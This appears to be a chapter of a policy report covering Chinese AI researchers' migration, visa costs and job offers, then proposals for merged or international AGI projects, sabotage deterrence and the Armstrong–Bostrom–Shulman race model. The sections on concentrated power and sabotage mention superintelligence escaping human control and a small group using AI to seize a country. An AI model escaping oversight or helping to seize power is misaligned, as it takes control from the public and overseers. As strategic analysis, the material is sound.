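To find out whether Chinese researchers in the United States were going home, Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked in China and three were elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. Sheehan called the result "honestly quite surprising" in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, because Chinese scientists in other fields had been leaving in larger numbers.

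Because the group is so small, the real rate of departure to China could easily be as low as 5 percent or as high as 17 percent. Everyone in it had settled in America by 2019, before the pandemic and the later visa restrictions, so the result is weak evidence about people who finished their doctorates in 2026. Even a low rate can matter a lot. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, returned to China after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023.

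*Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), a Hoover Institution study by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, examines the careers of the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Johnston and Zegart found past employers or universities for 271 of them, of whom 145 (53.5 percent) had never worked or studied outside China. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions train researchers who leave.

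The 70 percent figure does not show what share of researchers return to China, because the study began with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company and so would tend to miss those who stayed abroad. The study is much better evidence for its other conclusion, that a Chinese developer can reach the frontier with a team mostly trained in China. Ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had spent their whole recorded careers there.

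American training still contributed. The 80 authors who had worked or studied in the United States were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. They made up about 30 percent of the authors with known careers, compared with 24 percent in the first version of the study, which Stanford HAI summarised in 2025. DeepSeek may be getting better at attracting people with foreign experience, but the newer version also used a stricter rule for including authors.

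### What changes in visa rules cause

Ma and Yang suggest that more Chinese researchers stay at home because China's AI industry has more jobs and American visas are harder to get, but their data cannot separate the two causes. The trend also began well before the latest restrictions. Authors submitted their papers for the 2025 conference in May 2025, four months before the H-1B fee and five before the K visa, so neither measure can explain much of the count.

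American consulates issued 40,034 student visas to Chinese nationals between May and August 2025, 34 percent fewer than the 61,075 issued in the same months a year earlier, according to *Indian students hit hardest US visas fall 62 percent, twice than China* (2026). The cause is hard to identify, but consulates stopped booking student interviews for several weeks that summer, and this probably contributed more to the fall than the administration's threat that spring to revoke Chinese students' visas. The threat was not aimed at Indian students, yet the number of visas issued to them fell by 62 percent.

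The H-1B lottery provides better evidence, because chance decides which employers get their workers. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen compared companies that won and lost in the 2006 and 2007 lotteries. Winning an extra visa had little or no effect on a company's patents, and the new worker largely replaced someone the company would otherwise have employed. Stephen Dimmock, Jiekun Huang and Scott Weisbenner found larger benefits for start-ups. Those with more luck in the lottery were more likely to raise further money and to be sold successfully or list their shares.

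Some of the jobs move abroad when visas run out. Britta Glennon found that after the annual H-1B limit fell sharply in 2004, multinational companies hired more people at their foreign offices, particularly in Canada, India and China. They added roughly three or four jobs abroad for every ten visas they failed to get. Most of the workers in these studies wrote ordinary business software, so the numbers might not hold for AI researchers. AI companies would probably still move some jobs abroad, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have London offices where they can put a researcher who can't get into the United States. Britain would then gain a researcher whose work still belonged to an American company.

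The H-1B fee could eventually allow a good study of AI hiring specifically, because it applied to people abroad but generally not to graduates already in America, and the courts stopped it on known dates. Economists could compare hiring in the two groups before and after each change.

### Offers in San Francisco, London and Hangzhou

Suppose a Chinese citizen has just finished a doctorate in machine learning at an American university and has job offers from a frontier developer in San Francisco, a company laboratory in London and DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

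| | San Francisco | London | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly salary, before shares | $300,000–690,000 at Anthropic; $200,000–530,000 at OpenAI | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000) at the government's AI Security Institute; companies can pay more | Up to 1.54 million yuan (about $210,000) at DeepSeek |
| Right to stay | Normally up to three years after the degree, then an H-1B or O-1 | Two or three years on a graduate visa, or up to five on a Global Talent visa | Unlimited |
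| Country's share of known AI supercomputing | About 75% | Very small | About 15% |
| Travel | Free to leave, with some risk of not getting back in | Free, but long absences can delay settlement | Free at first; may need approval once she is important |
| Moving to a competitor | No enforceable ban in California, but the new employer must handle her visa | Up to a year's paid wait for some Google DeepMind staff | Employers can impose a wait of up to two years |

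The San Francisco salaries come from visa filings that Business Insider examined in 2025, so they are for foreign staff. The DeepSeek figure is the top of a range advertised around the start of that year. A new graduate would usually get less than the maximum at any of these employers. The institute's salary is only a benchmark for London, because a Chinese citizen generally can't join the British civil service.

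Stock awards widen the gap, with OpenAI's averaging about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal. Chinese companies have started to respond. Headhunters in Beijing now offer Silicon Valley pay to Chinese-born engineers at Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to a Journal report summarised in Financial Radars' *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026). Stan also mentions Chinese AI and chip firms that give their engineers shares to keep them.

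The computing figures come from a 2025 dataset by the research group Epoch AI that covers only a fraction of the world's machines. They also understate the computing power she could use in London, because a laboratory there owned by an American company can run its experiments in American data centres. That access depends on the US government, as it does in San Francisco. The June 2026 export controls ended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff, including those in California.

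She would probably do best to start in San Francisco. The pay and compute are better, she has about three years to win the H-1B lottery or build a case for an O-1, and her employer may be able to move her to London if both fail. She can also go to Hangzhou later, when American experience would make her more valuable there. If she starts in Hangzhou and does well, officials may have to approve her trips abroad, and perhaps her family's. Someone who strongly wants to live near ageing parents, or who is tired of visa interviews, could reasonably choose Hangzhou anyway.

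DeepSeek could hire a researcher who took her doctorate at Tsinghua within a week, but an American employer would face immigration restrictions. Her degree would not give her a period of permitted work in America, and for most of the time between September 2025 and July 2026 an employer would have had to pay $100,000 to bring her in on an H-1B visa. A 2020 presidential proclamation also keeps out some graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military.

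### Government offers beside company pay

No government scheme can outbid a frontier developer for someone who mainly wants money. The New York Times reported that in 2025 Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years, more than three times Britain's entire Global Talent Fund. Qiming's largest reported bonus roughly equals one year's salary at the top of Anthropic's range.

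Grants matter more to people who want to run their own laboratory. In a 2023 study, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang found that the branch of Thousand Talents for younger scientists attracted good researchers but generally not the very best. After returning, the recruits published more than comparable scientists who stayed abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams. Professors who run laboratories rarely build frontier models themselves, but they train the students whom developers later hire.

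A visa fee also deters companies less when salaries are high. Over the six years that an H-1B normally lasts, $103,265 comes to about $17,000 a year, or less than 6 percent of a $300,000 salary. Anthropic or OpenAI would readily pay that for a researcher they wanted. A start-up offering $120,000 would have to pay 14 percent more, and might hire someone else. The fee would therefore help the largest developers compete with smaller American companies for foreign staff, even though it is meant to protect American workers.

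No salary can make up for a refused visa. In a Washington Post article summarised by 凤凰网, Ma argues that the United States should repeal the 2020 proclamation because US progress in AI depends heavily on people from China. Repeal would cost almost nothing and would reach researchers before they settled into careers in Beijing or Hangzhou. Some of the people admitted would have links to Chinese military research, so consulates would have to judge applicants individually, which takes more time and better-informed officers than excluding a whole category.

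## Proposals for a single state-backed AI project

Visas, investments and export controls leave AI developers as separate companies. Some writers think governments should go further and combine the best researchers, chips and model weights in one project, under one state or several. Most of these proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or beat people at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any person. By December 2026 no government had announced a merger of its leading developers, but the American government had much more influence over its own than it had in 2024.

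### Merging the American developers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* that June. In one of them, *The Project*, he predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected frightening demonstrations of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in AI labs, to change opinion in Washington.

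Aschenbrenner expected developers, cloud companies and the government to form a joint venture through defence contracts, much as the Pentagon works with Boeing. He did not think officials would have to seize the companies. The laboratories would merge "voluntarily", a word he put in quotation marks himself. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. The companies could sell civilian products later, as Boeing built airliners after its bombers.

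Aschenbrenner presents the project as a forecast, but he also calls it the only sane option. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to his essays, objects that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes such a struggle more likely. The period his forecast covers has not ended. The alarm over Fable 5 in June 2026 was the kind he had in mind, but the government responded with 18 days of export controls and a review procedure, which fell far short of a merger.

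In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of 32 recommendations. The commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) asked Congress to fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to give their supplies the Pentagon's highest priority rating. The plan was milder than its name suggests, since the companies would keep their staff and model weights. Axios (2025) noted that politicians of both parties wanted to beat China but had little appetite for regulating AI companies. A programme that mostly pays those companies fits both preferences.

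In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, China gathers its AI researchers around one company in 2026 and builds them a guarded site beside a nuclear power station. Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American model early in 2027. The American president responds with cyberattacks on the Chinese project and adds military and intelligence staff to the American developer's security team. In one of the two endings, the president also uses the Defense Production Act to shut down rival American AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to the leading developer.

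China has not publicly merged its developers in this way. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI were still separate companies in late 2026, although the government reportedly controlled some of their researchers' travel.

### Gradual control, a shared laboratory and the Manchester Compact

A government can also gain control slowly, through contracts and rules, without creating a new institution. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis predicted that the US government would choose this route over outright ownership. Their prediction looks right so far, since in 2026 the government put an "any lawful use" clause into its contracts, recalled one developer's models and set up reviews before release.

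In June President Trump also said that the government might take shares in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund", to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Anthropic was staying out of it. Like Abu Dhabi's investments, a minority stake would not by itself give the government the model weights or a say over releases.

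In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for full public ownership, describing AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that every major technological revolution prompts calls for political control, always with the same arguments. That record is a good reason for scepticism, but the American government kept nuclear weapons for itself, and few people now think it should have left them to companies.

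Other proposals would put several governments in charge. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from doing so, and Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek would have to stop training new frontier models.

*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research group Forethought, looks for a form of state-backed project that governments might accept more easily. In a podcast about the series, Forethought's Rose Hadshar discusses a coalition led by the United States and modelled on Intelsat, which several governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat's members invested in the network and voted according to their shares, and the American share began at about 61 percent. The US government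 might like a similar arrangement for AGI, but Britain and Japan would have to help pay for a laboratory in which the United States could have most of the votes. The members would also have to agree on where to put the data centre.

Britain's own proposal is much less ambitious. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" to keep AI under human control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

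- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, including science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20 countries, which include the United States and China, to sign the compact at a summit in November 2027. The third aim might have helped Britain's AI Security Institute in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. But Britain would need the US government's help to enforce it, and Trump wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

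| Proposal | Companies | Staff | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | Merge into a joint venture with the government | Core researchers move to a secure site | Held under government protection |
| The commission's programme | Stay separate, with federal contracts and priority supplies | Stay with their employers | Stay with the developers |
| Gradual control | Stay separate, under more rules | Stay, perhaps with more vetting | Stay, under stricter security rules |
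| Multinational AGI Consortium | Stop developing the most advanced AI | Some could join the consortium | The consortium holds those of new frontier models |
| Manchester Compact | Stay separate, with outside checks | Stay with their employers | Stay with the developers |

### Better security and time for safety work

Supporters of a single project worry most about theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. The public evidence is narrower, since Linwei Ding's conviction proves a large theft of chip and software secrets from Google, but not the theft of a frontier model's weights. Aschenbrenner argues that no private company can withstand a determined Chinese effort without help from American intelligence agencies, which is plausible whether or not Chinese spies have already penetrated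 the laboratories.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) acknowledges that a single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. But if it were larger than all of today's developers combined, its many people and buildings could give spies more targets than they have now. China would also try harder and sooner to infiltrate it. Klaus Fuchs spied inside the Manhattan Project despite its guarded sites and compartmentalized information.

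The government could also provide or require vetting, guards and isolated computers at several companies without merging their laboratories, which answers much of the security argument for a single project. Protecting several sites would cost more than protecting one, but a merger would also have large drawbacks. Many leading researchers in America are foreign citizens who might not pass the vetting, and others could resign rather than move to a secure site in the desert.

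The second argument for a single project is that it would be freer to slow down. A company that spends six months on extra safety tests may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. A single project with a long lead over China could use some of that lead for testing, and no domestic competitor would overtake it.

Forethought doubts the difference would be that large. Regulation could also restrain competing companies, and competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine each other's products and customers may prefer the safer one. Teams inside a merged project could also race each other. The lead over China might even shrink if the new project became bureaucratic or China merged its own laboratories in response. And politicians who had created a project to beat China would find it hard to explain why it should pause.

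### Concentrated power

Aschenbrenner thinks elected governments, with their courts and established chains of command, are much safer guardians of superintelligence than chief executives. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, shares his worry about executives but points out that the president alone can order an American nuclear launch. Members of Congress have proposed limits on that authority, and most Americans are uncomfortable with it, according to polls. Moving a decision from Sam Altman or Dario Amodei to the president would give it to someone voters can remove, but one person would still be making it.

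Forethought expects a merger of AI developers to concentrate power. The project would control resources now divided among competitors, and no rival would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its mistakes. It would have less reason to sell its best models to the public. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent institutions to resist either one. In the worst case, a small group with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to take over the country.

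The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows an advantage of having several developers. Anthropic could refuse to supply its models for mass surveillance, and the Pentagon could buy from OpenAI instead. With a single state-backed project, the Pentagon would have had no other supplier, and a researcher who objected would have had no other American frontier laboratory to join. A federal court also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the government would have even more influence over employees of its own project.

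Good design could reduce the danger. Forethought suggests a central project that only trains basic models and tests their safety, while private companies adapt the models and sell access to them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven safety features for a project under direct American government control. But a project with enough power could ignore its own rules, and Forethought has not seen a plan that would reliably prevent this. It tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but adds that a well-run single project could easily be better than several badly regulated ones.

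A merger is not inevitable. If training AGI cost $100 billion and the market for it brought in $250 billion, two companies could each train it, split the revenue and still make a profit. Competition law also discourages monopolies. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* adds that governments mostly buy the electricity, steel and computing their armed forces depend on. The comparison is limited because an AI model, unlike a steel industry, is something a rival could copy onto a few disks.

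### Whether rivals would sabotage the project

A single project might provoke sabotage as well as spying. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded, because waiting would be more dangerous than acting if superintelligence could give an enemy permanent military superiority or escape everyone's control.

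Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI, partly because China would easily notice a huge new facility and treat it as a threat. They expect attacks on such a project to escalate. Insiders might first corrupt a training run, hackers could then damage the data centre's power or cooling, and missiles could destroy it if everything else failed. Since the United States and China could each do this to the other, neither could safely try for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the two countries.

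Critics have doubted almost every step. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a state may not know how close its rival is to a breakthrough, because better algorithms can produce one without a larger data centre. A frightened government might also attack a project that was far from one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never needed perfect intelligence. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether sabotage would be effective enough. For example, a strike on a building does not destroy copies of the weights kept elsewhere.

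The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it looks, because a threat of sabotage is harder to believe than a nuclear power's threat to retaliate after an attack. A state that relied on sabotage would have to strike first, possibly at a commercial data centre, and risk war with a nuclear power over a danger that had not yet appeared.

Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres in March 2026 are the closest precedent for a strike meant to stop a rival from building superintelligence, but Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun. China would probably prefer spies and hackers to missiles, because it could deny responsibility for them. Even so, the threat of attack is a reason not to gather everything at one site, where a single successful attack would do the most damage.

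### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show why the number of competitors and the hostility between them might affect safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability *1 − s* and otherwise works safely.

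A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all teams choose the same level of safety. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s × e* to it, so the expected gain is *εse/µ*. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those happen with probability *1/n*, so the expected cost is *ε/n*. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its choice alone, the gain and the cost are equal:

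*s = µ / (e × n)*

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster when *µ* = 1. At that value, the most capable team taking full precautions would only tie with the least capable team taking none.

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

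With five teams, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 80 to 60 percent. Going from five teams to two, with enmity still at 1, reduces the risk to 50 percent. If capability mattered twice as much (*µ* = 2), the risk with five teams at an enmity of 1 would be 60 percent, because a team would gain less by cutting corners.

In the model, merging laboratories reduces risk only if it does not make the remaining rivals much more hostile. Six teams with an enmity of 0.3 face the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 0.9, about 44 percent, because the risk depends only on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. If the United States and China each merged their laboratories and came to see the contest as a fight for survival, the added hostility could cancel the whole benefit.

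Information usually increases the risk. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 face no risk if they know neither team's capability, but about 42 percent if they know both, because the leader lowers its safety level when the other team is close behind. Theft has a similar effect. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.5. If a spy halves the lead, safety falls to 0.25 and the risk rises from 50 to 75 percent. Better security would therefore also give the leader more time for precautions, which is the best link between the two arguments for a single project.

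Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams, which generally increase the danger, can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

### How the model compares with 2026

A single value of *e* cannot describe the enmity between every pair of teams. Enmity looks high between the American and Chinese governments, as the order against Meta's purchase of Manus suggests. It seems lower and more mixed among American developers, which compete for the same contracts, though employees of OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic against the Pentagon.

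Developers can buy and test each other's released models, so their situation is closer to full information than to ignorance, which is the safer case. They know less about each other's unpublished methods and models, which explains why someone might secretly record a developer's meetings.

The assumption that safety slows a team down partly fits what happened, since the new filter on Fable 5 made the product slightly less useful. But the model behind it omits the government, which can now make a developer that skimps on safety lose its newest product for weeks. That gives developers more reason to take precautions, at least against the risks officials notice.

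The assumption that the race will have one winner fits the events of 2026 least well. No developer had won, and companies kept releasing better models every few months. The assumption might become more accurate if AI begins to improve itself with little human help, because a small lead could then grow quickly. Burnham told Parliament in November that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months".

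Developers' capabilities are not independent draws either, because developers hire each other's researchers, train on the outputs of each other's models and read each other's papers. These practices tend to keep the leading teams close together, and in the model, close competitors take more risks. The numbers in the table are illustrations rather than estimates of the actual chance of a disaster, because nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for real companies.

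### What governments had adopted by December 2026

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, differs from proposals for a single state-backed AI project. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as an effort by 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and national laboratories to use AI for science. Officials compared its urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project's, according to 虎嗅网, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright had already called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

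Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission by July 2026, when the Energy Department chose 278 research projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). The projects include work on nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The mission gives scientists AI tools but does not merge developers, move their staff or take their model weights. Its budget is about a sixth of what Anthropic raised in one funding round in February.

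The government has done more to supervise the companies. In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It soon told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The companies that agreed to outside audits under the White House Accord have set January dates for board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). An intelligence chief now oversees much of this work, as Aschenbrenner might have expected, but the developers remain private competitors.

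No group of governments has founded an international AGI project. Britain has created a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham chairs, and budgeted another £500 million for frontier model testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services. Its AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. The Manchester Compact is still a proposal, and the institute has not yet published the standards it promised to release before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The European Union's planned gigafactories would give developers computing power but would not create a common frontier laboratory.
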